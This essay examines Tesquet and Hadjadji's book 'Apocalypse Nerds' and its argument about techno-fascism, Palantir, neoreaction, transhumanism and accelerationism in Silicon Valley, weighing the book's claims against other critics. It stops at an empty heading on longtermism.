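# Olivier Tesquet and "Apocalypse Nerds": a French critique of Silicon Valley's politics and its ideas about AI

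## Who is Olivier Tesquet, and what led him from surveillance to Silicon Valley's politics?

Olivier Tesquet is a French investigative journalist who has written about surveillance technology for years. He works in the investigations unit of the weekly *Télérama*, where he covers technology's effects on society. In September 2025 he and the journalist Nastasia Hadjadji published *Apocalypse Nerds*, which argues that part of the American technology elite is building a new form of fascism. They call it techno-fascism, by which they mean roughly an authoritarian strain of free-market libertarianism that has combined with a fascist use of state power and works through digital infrastructure.

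The book is relevant to debates about artificial intelligence because it groups together investors who want AI to advance as fast as possible and thinkers who worry about humanity's survival over the very long term, and criticizes both. Readers convinced by its political argument may be tempted to dismiss the worry about survival too, but whether the argument justifies that is a separate and harder question.

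Tesquet came to Silicon Valley's politics through his reporting on the companies that sell surveillance equipment and the states that buy it.

### Two books on surveillance

In 2017 Tesquet revealed that French companies had sold Egypt surveillance equipment that was used to track and repress opponents and demonstrators. Maryse Artiguelong, vice-president of France's Human Rights League, remembered him for that story when she reviewed his book *À la trace* in the League's journal ("A la trace", *Hommes & Libertés*, 2020).

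The Paris publisher Premier Parallèle released *À la trace* (roughly, "On the Trail") in January 2020. Its subtitle describes the 256-page book as an investigation into "the new territories of surveillance", and Tesquet examines how both states and companies collect personal data. States keep files on people and have added cameras and facial recognition. Companies collect data more quietly. Some employers have made staff carry chips under the skin to track their movements, and voice assistants collect data in people's homes. Users themselves also give a great deal of information to the platforms and web companies they rely on.

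This commercial side usually stays out of sight until a scandal exposes it, as happened in 2013. People gave their data to Facebook, Apple or Google by using their services, and the companies kept it on their servers. The NSA, an American intelligence agency, obtained access to those servers, so it didn't have to build a collection system from scratch. Users found out only because Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked the fact.

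Tesquet traces the state's side of surveillance back to the history of identity papers. From 1781 the French authorities imposed a booklet on workers to monitor them. In the later nineteenth century Alphonse Bertillon, who worked for the Paris police, devised cards of body measurements for recognising repeat offenders and the insane. In 1912 the state applied the same technique to everyone without a fixed home, mainly Roma and fairground people, who had to carry an anthropometric identity booklet. In 1940 Marshal Pétain's government imposed an identity card on the whole French population.

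Tesquet's point, as Hommes & Libertés reports it, is that the most vulnerable people were the first to undergo these controls. The sequence also suggests that the group a measure starts with is a poor guide to where it stops. But the controls spread unevenly. The last of these steps came under an authoritarian government in a defeated country, and in the 1970s the French public fought a further one, a project called Safari that would have linked a large number of government files. Opposition to Safari led to France's data-protection law and to the CNIL, the authority that enforces it. Big files still continued, and *À la trace* also covers one of them, TES, the database behind French passports and identity cards, which critics nicknamed the "honest people's file".

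Covid-19 arrived a few months after *À la trace* came out, and Tesquet wrote a shorter sequel about how the surveillance economy takes advantage of the pandemic. Premier Parallèle published the 145-page book, *État d'urgence technologique* ("Technological State of Emergency"), in 2021. On the back cover, Tesquet (2021) presents the epidemic as a worldwide use case for the devices he had described in *À la trace*. Firms of every size that had been selling to the lucrative security market turned to tracking the sick instead. Tesquet calls this "an even more powerful lever than the fight against terrorism". Developers in many countries produced contact-tracing apps, and cameras checked whether people were wearing masks and keeping their distance.

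During lockdown, for example, the authorities used drones to enforce the order to stay at home, which many people could accept while the virus was spreading. In October 2020, a French bill on "global security" came up for debate. Among other things, it would allow drones to film public gatherings, a purpose unrelated to disease. Libération (2021) reported in January that the National Assembly had passed the bill at first reading and that the Senate was due to examine it in March. In the same article, Tesquet asked whether the middle of a lockdown was really the best time to discuss which individual liberties people were prepared to give up.

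The Observatoire des multinationales, a French group that monitors large companies, also treats 2020 as a turning point. In its account, that year opened a new market and lent credibility to technologies that had been marginal, such as video surveillance with automatic image analysis. But it dates the start of the trend to the early 2000s and places the events of 2020 within a wider political turn towards security. The pandemic therefore probably sped up something already under way, which is consistent with Tesquet's statement that the crisis made the devices legitimate and "accelerated" their becoming ordinary. A book published in 2021 could not yet show that the measures would outlast the emergency, though the drone bill suggested they might.

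According to the back cover, people often ask Tesquet whether they should fear the spread of mass surveillance, and he wonders whether "massification of surveillance" is a better description. He presumably means many devices controlled by many different parties, rather than one all-seeing agency.

### From companies to doctrines

Much of this comes back in the work on *Apocalypse Nerds*. Outside the book, the fullest statement of it is *L'avenir du technofascisme* (Hadjadji and Tesquet, 2026), a long interview in the review *La Grande Conversation*. There Tesquet describes Palantir, the data-analysis company co-founded by the investor Peter Thiel, as a business that feeds on crises, in the past terrorism and now wars and migration. This is the argument of 2021, when the list of crises also included a virus. He also says that police forces and intelligence agencies have handed over to Palantir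 their capacity to analyse and decide. This takes the old theme of private firms doing the state's work much further than contracts for drones or cameras.

Tesquet then makes a claim that doesn't follow from his earlier argument, that Palantir is "a theory of the state". The firms on the back cover of *État d'urgence technologique* are opportunists that pivot when they see a market. Palantir's founders, by contrast, have a view of what government ought to be, and the product is a means of bringing it about. This idea is new in the 2025 book, and it changes the kind of evidence Tesquet needs. Contracts and export records can establish what a company sold and to whom, but to find out what its founder thinks the sale is for, he has to turn to essays, manifestos, podcasts and the philosophers these people like to cite.

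He has kept some of a business reporter's habits. He has suggested reading these investors' portfolios as political manifestos, and when one of the interviewers, Henri Verdier, brought this up, Tesquet said it was truer of Thiel than of anyone. He counts Thiel's political spending as part of the same portfolio. He thinks Thiel's seminars on the Antichrist deserve analysis, but that the fascination with them distracts from more concrete things, such as Thiel's recent investment in uranium enrichment. He also doesn't expect the doctrines to be consistent. He points to the list of names at the end of the investor Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which includes an Italian futurist and the novelist Ayn Rand alongside Ada Lovelace and Andy Warhol. Tesquet considers this a collage rather than a synthesis, and thinks left-wing readers are wrong to assume that a political movement needs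 a consistent doctrine before it can act.

That is a sensible warning, but if the ideas are a collage and consistency hardly matters to the people who hold them, it is harder to explain those people's actions by the ideas they quote.

Tesquet explicitly connects the first two of the three books on the back cover of the second. He doesn't connect them to *Apocalypse Nerds*, at least in the interview, where he mentions neither. That continuity is real enough, but it is an inference made by readers. When the authors came to speak in Montreuil, just outside Paris, the Café-Librairie Michèle Firk (2025) told customers in its notice, *Discussion autour du livre "Apocalypse nerds"*, that his interest in the subject would surprise nobody who knew his long work on surveillance technologies.

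### Nastasia Hadjadji and "No Crypto"

Hadjadji, by contrast, is a journalist and columnist who specialises in the political economy of digital technology. She says in the interview that she began the work that led to *Apocalypse Nerds* with her first book, *No Crypto*, on how Bitcoin "bewitched the planet", which Divergences published in 2023.

Hadjadji came to the subject through the enthusiasm for cryptocurrencies, in which Thiel, Andreessen and Elon Musk all took part. Looking into where that enthusiasm came from, she found a Californian computing counterculture, going back to the late 1960s, that the public remembers as anarchist. It was easygoing about drugs and morals. It was also fiercely hostile to economic regulation, and its members read Ayn Rand and the Austrian free-market economists. Hadjadji concluded that Silicon Valley has long had a reactionary wing, and that its reputation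 as uniformly progressive was always wrong. She credits other researchers with this finding, among them Sylvie Laurent, whose *La Contre-révolution californienne* (2025) covers the eugenicists and defenders of racial hierarchy in the same history.

Hadjadji brought the economics of the sector and a first sketch of its ideological origins, while Tesquet brought the surveillance industry and its dealings with the state. They do not explain how they divided the writing, and their answers in the Hadjadji and Tesquet interview overlap a good deal, but they differ in emphasis. Tesquet focuses on the sense of an approaching end that he hears in these circles, which he takes to be real anxiety about the present. Hadjadji calls her reading "more Marxist" and says that too much attention to ideology helps to hide what she regards as a fairly ordinary pursuit of money, including defence budgets. Tesquet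 follows the investments too, but the difference affects how seriously a reader should take what these billionaires say they believe.

### The book

The full title is *Apocalypse Nerds. Comment les techno-fascistes ont pris le pouvoir* ("How the Techno-Fascists Took Power"). Divergences, which had published *No Crypto*, released it in September 2025, and the podcast Trench Tech (2025) recorded an episode about it with the authors on the fourth of that month. *Les racines idéologiques du technofascisme*, an article on the same subject by a Canadian professor (Durand Folco, 2026), dates the book to 2026. This appears to be a mistake, since the article lists the same publisher and subtitle and mentions no new edition, and *La sommation technologique*, a French book of May 2026 (Regnauld, 2026), dates the original to 2025.

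The authors say the title has two sources. One is the film *Apocalypse Now*, which they combine with the image of the horsemen of the apocalypse to describe a band of entrepreneurs, financiers and ideologues who want to replace democracy. The other is an article by Thiel, "A time for truth and reconciliation", published in the *Financial Times* on 10 January 2025. Thiel used "apocalypse" in its original Greek sense of an unveiling or revelation, not a final catastrophe. The authors take him to mean that he will supply the instruments of the revelation, and they suspect he envisions an undemocratic order after it.

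The book is part investigation and part history of ideas. It traces the movement's ancestry to Joseph de Maistre and other writers who opposed the Enlightenment and the French Revolution. It compares the coalition around Donald Trump to the "Behemoth" of Franz Neumann, who in the 1940s described the Nazi state as a set of rival factions. It also looks at attempts to found private states run like companies, one of which, as Verdier recalled, selected its future citizens partly on "aesthetic" grounds. The Café-Librairie Michèle Firk notes how much the book owes to other authors, above all the historian Quinn Slobodian. Only the last two pages propose what to do about all this, which Verdier said was his one regret. Hadjadji replied that she and Tesquet could have said more clearly that resistance should start from material things, such as data centres and who owns them.

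Five people recur throughout the argument:

- Peter Thiel is an investor and co-founder of Palantir, who wrote in 2009 that he no longer believed freedom and democracy to be compatible.
- Elon Musk runs Tesla and SpaceX, owns the social network X, and allied himself with Trump in the 2024 election and the early months of the new administration.
- Marc Andreessen is a co-founder of the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and published the *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* in 2023.
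- Curtis Yarvin is a programmer and blogger who has argued since 2007, at first under the name Mencius Moldbug, that a kind of chief-executive king should replace democratic government.
- J.D. Vance is the vice-president of the United States. Thiel largely financed the campaign that took him to the Senate in 2022, and Tesquet sees him as the link between the technology investors and Trump's wider following.

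The bookshop's summary adds the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, to the same group. Neither is an obvious match for Yarvin, and the grouping rests on a claim that they share ideas with him, more than votes or money.

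## What does the book mean by techno-fascism, and is the word justified?

Techno-fascism combines authoritarian libertarianism with a fascist use of state power. American free-market thinkers developed the libertarian half from the 1980s onwards. In their interview, Hadjadji and Tesquet find the fascist half in the second Trump administration, whose way of exercising power Tesquet calls "fascisant", or tending towards fascism. Digital systems connect the two by letting private companies carry out some of what the state does. AUBP's *Philo aux Bains* (2025), a Swiss notice for an event about the book, describes the outcome as "a distributed, opaque form of power" in which the state reprogrammes itself like a start-up. Durand Folco cites several other writers who used the word "techno-fascism" in 2025.

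### From free markets to a chief-executive king

A traditional libertarian applies individual freedom to everything. Hadjadji explains that such a libertarian might defend prostitution, gun ownership and buying drugs on the principle that individuals decide for themselves what suits them. Paleolibertarians keep the free market but want a conservative and hierarchical society. Tesquet calls their idea of hierarchy segregationist, "not to say supremacist".

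He attributes the change to political weakness. Libertarians were marginal in the United States and needed allies, so in the 1980s and 1990s they moved towards the paleoconservatives, on the right of the Republican Party. They also moved from the think tanks of Washington to the South, above all to the Mises Institute in Alabama. He argues that this authoritarian variant then became the dominant form of American libertarianism.

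Tesquet's main example is the economist Hans-Hermann Hoppe, who published *Democracy: The God That Failed* in 2001. Hoppe argues that a king who owns his country has reason to preserve its value, while elected politicians, who hold it for a few years, have reason to use it up. Tesquet presents the book as a plea for a return to monarchy, though Hoppe says he is not a monarchist and would prefer no state at all. He does rank monarchy above democracy. He also holds that a libertarian order requires the physical exclusion of people who lead "alternative" lives, among whom Tesquet lists environmentalists, communists, homosexuals and people who live on state benefits. A doctrine of individual freedom can lead to expulsion because, if all land is private, its owners decide who may stay on it.

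The blogger Curtis Yarvin adopted the idea of government as property. *Cartographie des cyber-réacs*, Tamara Boussac's June 2026 review of *Les Lumières sombres* by the political theorist Arnaud Miranda, describes Yarvin's ideal state as a company that people consent to by contract. It would have customers rather than citizens. To create it, Yarvin wants to abolish what he calls the "Cathedral", the journalists, academics and civil servants who in his view defend liberal democracy out of self-interest.

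Neoreaction is the online movement that formed around Yarvin and the British philosopher Nick Land. Boussac lists the five principles Miranda finds in it: a belief in natural hierarchies of sex, race and class, a dark view of human nature, hatred of democracy, a right to secede from the state, and great optimism about technology. The first three resemble the ideas of Joseph de Maistre, who wrote against the French Revolution.

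Henri Verdier reasonably asked Tesquet and Hadjadji whether a tradition really linked Maistre to the book's subjects across two centuries, or whether they said so for the intellectual beauty of it. Hadjadji answered that the book's subjects belong to the European reaction against the French Revolution, and pointed to Thiel's taste for continental philosophy. Tesquet added that Yarvin openly claims this descent under the name "Dark Enlightenment", which Land used as the title of a series of posts in 2012. Tesquet thinks that Americans mixed the ideas with much else, and that Europeans are now importing the mixture.

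The last step in the argument, from these writers to the people who run technology companies, is the weakest. Tesquet reasons that libertarianism already dominated the technology elite's politics, so once paleolibertarians had taken over libertarianism, their doctrine became the elite's centre of gravity "almost mechanically". That doesn't follow, because an institute in Alabama can win an argument among libertarians without converting executives in California, many of whom have probably never read Hoppe. The other interviewer, Jean-Louis Missika, objected that Thiel and Andreessen are a minority in Silicon Valley and that the other company heads had rallied to Trump out of pragmatism. Tesquet more or less agreed, saying that Trump's nationalist supporters regard Thiel as a committed ideologue and distrust Jeff Bezos and Mark Zuckerberg as opportunists.

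### Hollowing out the state

Techno-fascists, as Hadjadji describes them, expect to hollow out the state ("il s'évide") rather than overthrow it. Their allies weaken democratic institutions from within, and private companies take over the functions those institutions can no longer perform. Eventually governments compete with private providers for residents and capital, and market competition determines which of them survive. She says the book presents this as the final stage of fragmentation, in which national sovereignty becomes obsolete. Redistribution disappears, while the army and the police remain in automated and partly privatised form.

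The authors see exactly the same method in Europe. At a far-right conference in Brussels, one of them came across the idea that nationalists should stay in the European Union to nibble away at it from inside.

One merit of this idea is that people can check it by asking which functions have moved, who now performs them, and whether the government could take them back. The authors' best example is Palantir.

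### Palantir

Palantir's founders believed that American intelligence had failed before 11 September 2001 and that a private company could correct the failure. In-Q-Tel, the CIA's investment fund, supplied some of the first money. Tesquet recalls that a Reddit user later asked Thiel whether Palantir was a subsidiary of the CIA, and Thiel replied that it was the other way round. Tesquet takes this as Thiel's sincere view that the company is the larger entity and contains the state. But the reply was plainly a joke, and it isn't enough evidence to attribute a theory of government to Thiel.

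Police forces and intelligence agencies usually have plenty of data, but it is scattered across systems that don't work together. Palantir charges for software that connects the records and helps analysts understand them. A customer who leaves keeps the data but loses the means of making sense of it. Tesquet calls this a structural dependence and cites a dispute with the New York police in which Palantir was in a position to tell its customer to break the contract. He gives no date or document for the episode, and the words he attributes to the company sound like a paraphrase.

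Reporting on US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) provides stronger evidence. TechRadar's *Palantir to develop "ImmigrationOS" for ICE to speed up deportations* put the value of an April 2025 contract at almost $30 million. ICE wanted an algorithm for "targeting and enforcement prioritization", and the software would also help it locate people. The contract is small for an agency that spends billions of dollars a year, though a system's price is a poor measure of how hard it is to replace.

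Reporting also supports the division between data and analysis. *ICE to Pay LexisNexis Millions for Data to Feed to Palantir* (Cox, 2026) reports that ICE buys personal data from another company, LexisNexis, and that records indicate it wants to feed the data into a Palantir system.

The most telling case on dependence is from October 2026, when ICE cancelled a planned competition, worth $5 million to $10 million, for the system that tracks the screening of visa holders and applicants. It moved the system onto Foundry, Palantir's data platform, instead. *ICE cancels a $5 million to $10 million visa-vetting competition* (Tang, 2026) found that the official justification included no price, schedule or reason for choosing Palantir. One would expect this from a locked-in customer, but also from officials who like a supplier they already know, and the document doesn't show which explanation is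 right.

Tesquet goes further and says that the state has delegated both the choice of targets and the operational decision to an "algorithmic infrastructure". The evidence for this is thinner. An algorithm that ranks people for enforcement certainly influences who gets arrested, but to show that it determines who does, we would need to know how often officers depart from the ranking. *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App* (Loftus, 2026) describes a different failure, involving ELITE, an app built by Palantir that ICE uses to target immigrants. ICE let new recruits see restricted information in the app before they had passed background checks, and the government never published the legally required privacy assessment. This was serious carelessness with a powerful tool, but ICE was still in charge.

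TechRadar notes that Palantir has worked with ICE since 2014, when Barack Obama was president. The relationship lasted through administrations of both parties, so it can't be a product of techno-fascism as Tesquet defines it. At most, earlier administrations built something that a harsher one could use.

Tesquet calls Palantir a theory of the state ("une théorie de l'État"). In his account, its founders want a state that is largely automated, run by technicians, and not slowed by debate. He connects this idea to Carl Schmitt, the German jurist who joined the Nazi party in 1933 and held that politics rests on the distinction between friend and enemy. For Schmitt, the sovereign is whoever can designate the enemy, and Tesquet argues that designating enemies is all Palantir does.

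The comparison is clever, but it conflates deciding who counts as an enemy, as Schmitt's sovereign does, with finding people who fit a category someone else has chosen, as Palantir's software does. In ICE's case, the American government chooses the category. Tesquet says Palantir's head, Alex Karp, supports Trump's immigration policy, but that doesn't mean Karp makes it.

On 18 April 2026, Palantir published something like a theory of its own, a twenty-two-point manifesto on X that condenses Karp's book *The Technological Republic*. *Le manifeste de Palantir pour la domination*, a French translation with commentary, argues that Karp uses the language of democracy but leaves his real aim, a complete remaking of the American state, implicit. If this reading is right, it supports Tesquet, but it is very hard to refute because it relies on what Karp leaves unsaid.

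The company's public statements suggest a more familiar politics. It has advertised that it builds technology "to dominate", and an article in the French left-wing review Contretemps describes its leaders as nostalgic for the Cold War, when government, engineers and capital worked together for American military supremacy. That goal requires a strong state, at least abroad. Hadjadji accounts for this by arguing that they follow Schmitt's formula of a strong state and a sound economy, and keep only the part of government that uses force. With this qualification, "theory of the state" is a reasonable description, though it would also apply to many defence contractors of the 1950s.

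### Network states

Some of the same investors would rather start again elsewhere than change their current government. Balaji Srinivasan, a technology investor, proposes "network states", communities that form online, acquire territory and then seek recognition as countries. Hadjadji calls them laboratories of private sovereignty. The authors say the founders look for places with weak institutions where they can set up experimental enclaves. Hadjadji thinks capital is the real qualification for citizenship in such places.

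In January 2026, shortly after American forces had seized the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, she suggested that Venezuela and Greenland could offer oil, minerals and land for such "freedom cities", though she named no project that had obtained land there. The suggestion shows how much this second route depends on the first, since founders who want to escape from states would need the American army to secure the land for them.

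### Is it fascism?

Verdier told Hadjadji and Tesquet that he sometimes meets people who haven't opened the book because the word "fascist" in its subtitle makes them expect a militant tract. Hadjadji replied that people in France seem to think that only historians may use the category and that fascism is confined to the twentieth century. She and Tesquet rely on theorists who treat fascism not only as a regime but also as a process that can start again in "hybrid, mutant" forms when circumstances favour it. Techno-fascism is one of these forms. The philosopher Alberto Toscano also defends applying the category to the present, in Contretemps' *Contre le fascisme tardif*. Tesquet agrees with Hadjadji but thinks it healthy that people argue about the word, because so much depends on it.

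*Apocalypse Nerds* is right that nobody should have to be a historian to use a historical concept. Treating fascism as a process also allows people to raise the alarm before a dictatorship is complete, when an alarm is useful. But if fascism can be partial, hybrid and mutant, it is difficult to say what would show that a government is *not* on the way to it. The artist Grégory Chatonsky, in *Du technofascisme au vectofascisme*, complains that the term offers an immediate, "almost journalistic" reading of events and that its spread shows how little conceptual content it has. The book's definition needs some features that stay the same when everything else changes.

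Tesquet proposes a definition from the historian Roger Griffin, who put at the centre of fascism the belief that a purge will bring about the rebirth of a decayed nation. He finds this idea of rebirth among both transhumanists, who want technology to overcome the limits of the body, and the religious right. The definition fits "Make America Great Again" very well but the technology investors less well, because in full it also requires a populist ultra-nationalism. Investors who dream of leaving the nation for a private enclave are hardly nationalists, and Hadjadji herself calls their outlook profoundly aristocratic. By Griffin's test, the fascist element comes mainly from Trump's movement, and the investors are its allies.

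Tesquet draws on Franz Neumann's *Behemoth*, which describes the Nazi state as a collection of rival factions. In his summary, the regime drew its strength from organising their conflicts, and Hitler's role was to make the factions live together. Tesquet sees the same pattern in Washington, where technology investors, evangelicals and nationalists disagree about almost everything but have the same enemies. These are liberal democracy, international law and, in Hadjadji's list, people ranging from immigrants to Greta Thunberg.

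This is a good reply to people who think that such a quarrelsome coalition can't be fascist. The historian Robert Paxton, whom Regnauld quotes at the head of *La sommation technologique*, makes a similar point when he compares fascist regimes to a two-part glue, in which radicals and conservatives bond through a shared hatred of liberalism. But the model can't show that a coalition *is* fascist. Missika interrupted Tesquet to say that the same is true of any government, and American history supports his point. As Boussac recalls, from the 1950s the writers around the magazine *National Review* set out to unite anticommunists, libertarians and religious traditionalists in an electoral majority. They too had a common enemy, and they fought it through elections.

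The case for the term "techno-fascism" therefore depends on how the administration uses its power, and on this "Apocalypse Nerds" offers more assertion than comparison. The book would need to explain why "authoritarian" is too weak a word.

Neumann's model also doesn't answer the objection that comes out of Miranda's work. Miranda thinks neoreaction has had real success, because it has helped to reshape politics in democracies. But he warns that divisions between the currents of Trumpism may prevent that success from lasting, and Boussac adds that nothing suggests anyone other than Trump could hold them together. Neumann's model, at least as Tesquet explains it, predicts a similar problem, since the factions need a leader to arbitrate between them. Tesquet expects J.D. Vance to link them, but he also describes Vance as Thiel's political creation, which could make him a poor arbiter.

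Boussac herself also observes that neoreaction is split among many people and theories, which often contradict one another. She wonders whether it is a social movement at all. She notes that conservative ideas changed American politics when they became part of everyday life in the suburbs, and nobody has yet shown that Yarvin's ideas have spread much beyond the internet and a circle of rich or powerful readers.

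Irénée Regnauld, whose book reached French bookshops on 11 September 2026, mentions in his introduction that people now use "technofascism" to describe the authoritarian phase that Silicon Valley is imposing on the world. He cites *Apocalypse Nerds* in a footnote to that word, but says almost nothing about the book and passes no judgement on it. He then recalls that French opponents of nuclear power were already denouncing "electro-fascism" in the 1970s. He means this as a reminder of an honourable tradition of protest, but it is also a reason for some caution, because France built its reactors and remained a democracy.

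Regnauld argues that the technology sector is not a single ideological bloc and that the reactionaries are only one tendency within it. He adds that their mix of advanced technology and conservative restoration is old, and calls it "reactionary modernism", a term from Jeffrey Herf's study of the roots of Nazism. Neither point weakens the authors' case, because Tesquet also distinguishes between ideologues and opportunists, and a precedent from the prehistory of Nazism makes the word "fascism" look more apt.

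Regnauld's account of France is a more serious challenge. Guillaud (2026), in *Dépasser les binarismes de la tech*, reports that Regnauld sees an "ordinary fascisation of the state" more than a techno-fascism. It grows out of existing trends: the administration's habit of keeping files, wider police powers, harsher immigration law and the pursuit of the poor. Guillaud takes "techno-fascism" here to mean that digital technology is authoritarian by nature, which is not how Hadjadji and Tesquet define it. Regnauld hasn't rejected the word either. When Lefèvre (2026), in *La technologie n'est pas intrinsèquement fasciste*, asked him to define it, he began with public systems that sort and watch people. Still, his explanation fits some of the evidence better than theirs does. It accounts for a Palantir contract in 2014, and it matches the history of identity papers that Tesquet himself told in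 *À la trace*, in which officials started keeping files on people without the influence of Californian philosophy.

An unsigned blog post from Points d'ancrage, *Au-delà de Thiel & Musk, comprendre le techno-fascisme comme processus structurel* (2025), takes this argument to its extreme. It names *Apocalypse Nerds* as one of the books that risk mistaking symptoms for causes. The post argues that Thiel and Musk are products of a capitalism that turns everything into data, and that others would replace them if they vanished. It adds that attacking them lets more respectable capitalists, who use the same systems, pose as the reasonable alternative. Hadjadji would probably accept much of this, since she is also interested in who owns the infrastructure. But the post treats techno-fascism as an inevitable result of digital capitalism, so it cannot explain why Thiel paid for Vance's Senate campaign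 when most of his peers did not.

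## What do the authors say about longtermism, accelerationism and transhumanism?

In their interview, Hadjadji and Tesquet say a good deal about transhumanism, mention accelerationism briefly and don't discuss longtermism. The most direct link between the book and longtermism comes from the Café-Librairie Michèle Firk, which wrote in its notice that neoreactionaries, longtermists and "effective accelerationists" can be told apart, but that this is no reason to deny the political ground they share. This is one sympathetic bookseller's summary of the book, so it can't be treated as the authors' own argument.

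### Transhumanism

Transhumanists think people should use technology to overcome human limits, including ageing and death. The biologist Julian Huxley popularised the word "transhumanism" in a 1957 essay, and the philosophers Nick Bostrom and David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. The association's declaration defends people's freedom to extend their lives and enhance their minds and bodies, but also warns of serious risks from new technologies. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, the writer Ozy Brennan gives examples of such enhancements, including indefinitely long lives, echolocation and mathematical talent equal to John von Neumann's. Transhumanists usually argue that doctors already fight ageing one disease at a time, and that it is hard to say where they should stop.

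Hadjadji thinks disgust lies behind the technology elite's hopes of uploading their brains to machines, founding colonies in space and not dying. In her account, they cannot bear that flesh is fallible and perishable, or that the Earth will also come to an end. She says this "aristocracy of techno-capital" behaves as if it had already left its body behind.

The step from contempt for the body to contempt for the Earth is the part with political consequences, since people who regard the planet as disposable have less reason to look after it. But wanting to live longer doesn't require contempt for the body, and somebody who expects to be alive in 2300 has a stronger personal interest in the climate than most voters do. Tesquet also gives a more sociological explanation, which is that these people come to see humanity as a problem to solve because they live among others like them, protected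 from ordinary social experience.

When Henri Verdier remarked that the promised escape from death was meant for about a hundred thousand people, Hadjadji answered, "Obviously, for an elite." Neither gave a source for the number. Hadjadji compares the outlook to the society of the *ancien régime*, with wealth as a sign of divine election, and says that such enormous inequality needs a divine justification. The charge is wrong as a description of transhumanist doctrine, at least for Bostrom, who argued in *Transhumanist Values* that everyone should have the chance to become "posthuman" and that it would be worse if only a tiny elite did. It is more plausible as a prediction, because rich people are paying for much of the research and nothing in Bostrom's essay obliges them to share the results.

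Tesquet makes the charge of eugenics, the attempt to improve a population's heredity by controlling who has children or which children are born. He traces part of today's American obsession with birth rates to Europe, and names the French billionaire Pierre-Édouard Stérin, who has called for many more births "of European stock". He says Silicon Valley has given the idea a technical form, with children made to measure and optimised family lines. The authors use the name *Grokgemeinschaft* for the community that founders of private states dream of, after Musk's chatbot Grok and the Nazi *Volksgemeinschaft*, or "people's community". They describe a society of engineers that runs on performance, calculation and selection, "including biological" selection. Hadjadji adds that techno-fascists regard democracy itself as "dysgenic" and outdated.

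This criticism has some basis. Huxley was president of Britain's Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962, and companies now sell IVF patients genetic scores for their embryos. Bostrom apologised in 2023 for a racist email about intelligence that he had sent to a transhumanist mailing list in the 1990s. But parents choosing an embryo is very different from a state sterilising people, and Tesquet doesn't discuss the difference. A critic can answer that thousands of free choices may lead to the same ranking of human lives, but would need to show why.

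His history is also doubtful, because he shows that Stérin resembles Silicon Valley but not that either influenced the other. Hadjadji, drawing on Sylvie Laurent, describes the Californian eugenicists, who are a source much closer to Palo Alto.

### Salvation by machine

Transhumanism is also the authors' best evidence that the coalition around Trump might split. Tesquet says that techno-fascism was received rather coolly at a recent National Conservative Conference, a gathering of the American nationalist right. He attributes this to rival ideas of transcendence. The promise of salvation through artificial intelligence is in direct tension with a worldview based on God, revelation and a moral order, and he thinks the two sides can form only a tactical alliance.

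The doctrines may conflict, but Tesquet also describes people who seem to combine them without strain. Katherine Boyle, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, presents venture investment as a way of taking part in the coming of God's kingdom on Earth. Tesquet compares her to the Baptist oilmen of Texas, who felt that they were doing God's will while they got rich. Thiel, too, calls himself a Christian.

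Some Catholic writers are less accommodating. Benanti (2026), a Franciscan who advises the pope on AI, argues in *L'hérésie américaine* that Thiel's religion is heresy and not Christianity. *Meet TESCREAL, Silicon Valley's New Faith* (Sammons, 2026), published in the American magazine *Crisis*, calls the beliefs of many people behind the AI boom a new religion and an "ape of Catholicism". These articles confirm that believers can see the rift Tesquet describes, but not that anyone will lose votes because of it.

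### Accelerationism

The word "accelerationism" comes up in the interview only because Verdier asked, laughing, whether there should be a left-wing kind. Hadjadji said she had read some of its authors very sceptically but thought they had noticed something interesting, that technological capitalism had captured the left's old ability to invent utopias.

Regnauld also describes a left-wing accelerationism. In a manifesto, Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams argued that the left should seize the technical power of capitalism instead of slowing it down, and use it to give people more free time. Regnauld thinks the idea never had enough popular support. He writes that accelerationism has since "changed sides" and now means a religion of technical progress on the far right. Nick Land connects the two versions. Srnicek and Williams cite him, and he had argued since the 1990s that capital and technology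 drive each other forward in a process that humans do not control.

Marc Andreessen borrows Land's phrase "techno-capital machine" in the *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. He argues that nearly everything good in modern life comes from growth, which technology and markets produce by reinforcing each other. He therefore wants energy and intelligence to increase without limit. He also claims that more technology can solve any material problem, including those that earlier technology caused. He says that AI will save lives and that anyone who delays it is responsible for the deaths it would have prevented, which he calls a form of murder.

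The historical part of Andreessen's argument is strong. Brennan, who makes a similar point against critics of growth, notes that for most of history only half of all children lived to fifteen, and that 96% do now. But we can infer little about any particular invention from a good average. Andreessen's argument also depends on AI being more like vaccines than nuclear weapons, which he mostly assumes.

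"Effective accelerationism", or e/acc, began online in 2022 among pseudonymous writers. The best known, "Beff Jezos", is the physicist Guillaume Verdon. In their founding notes, the writers argue from thermodynamics that matter tends to organise itself into systems that capture and use more and more energy, such as life, intelligence and markets. On this view, people who build AI are following a tendency of the universe, and people who want central control of AI are getting in the way. The writers profess no particular loyalty to biological life, and contrast this with transhumanism. The argument is weakest where it moves from physics to ethics, because even if the universe did favour systems that consume more energy, that wouldn't make them good.

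Verdier mentioned people who think humanity's purpose is to consume all the energy in the universe, but the conversation moved on. Tesquet came closest to the subject when he discussed Thiel's investment in uranium enrichment. He sees in it a "fantasy" of unlimited energy for infinite growth, with small reactors or nuclear fusion powering the AI industry. Hadjadji attacks a similar attitude under the name "carbo-fascism", the wish to pump all the oil and gas and speed up every engine of growth while trusting technology to deal with the damage later. The hosts of Trench Tech list "the accelerationism of elites" as one part of a coherent project, but the phrase is theirs, not Tesquet's or Hadjadji's.

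The word "coherent" also fits badly with Tesquet's view that the list of names at the end of Andreessen's manifesto is a collage with no identifiable doctrine behind it. He connects this to how the ideas spread, through blogs, podcasts and newsletters whose authors treat universities as an enemy. Andy Warhol's inclusion supports his view of the list. But the list also includes Friedrich Hayek, Ludwig von Mises, Milton Friedman and the economist Julian Simon, who argued that population growth makes resources more abundant, and it opens with two of the e/acc writers. Most of the people on it share a faith in markets and growth, which is a familiar doctrine.

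Tesquet complains more broadly that these men hold a "near-monopoly" on the future. His example is the pay package worth up to a trillion dollars that Tesla's shareholders approved for Musk. He admits that Musk may never receive most of it, but thinks the vote endorsed the idea that everyone's access to the future depends on one person. But a shareholder vote mainly shows what shareholders hope to gain from their shares. Hadjadji's version is more convincing, because she partly blames her own side. She says the left has too little doctrine of its own on technology, and that the dominant utopias are now those of technological capitalism. If she is right, the investors dominate ideas about the future partly because the left has offered too few alternatives.

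### Longtermism and Bostrom's sum

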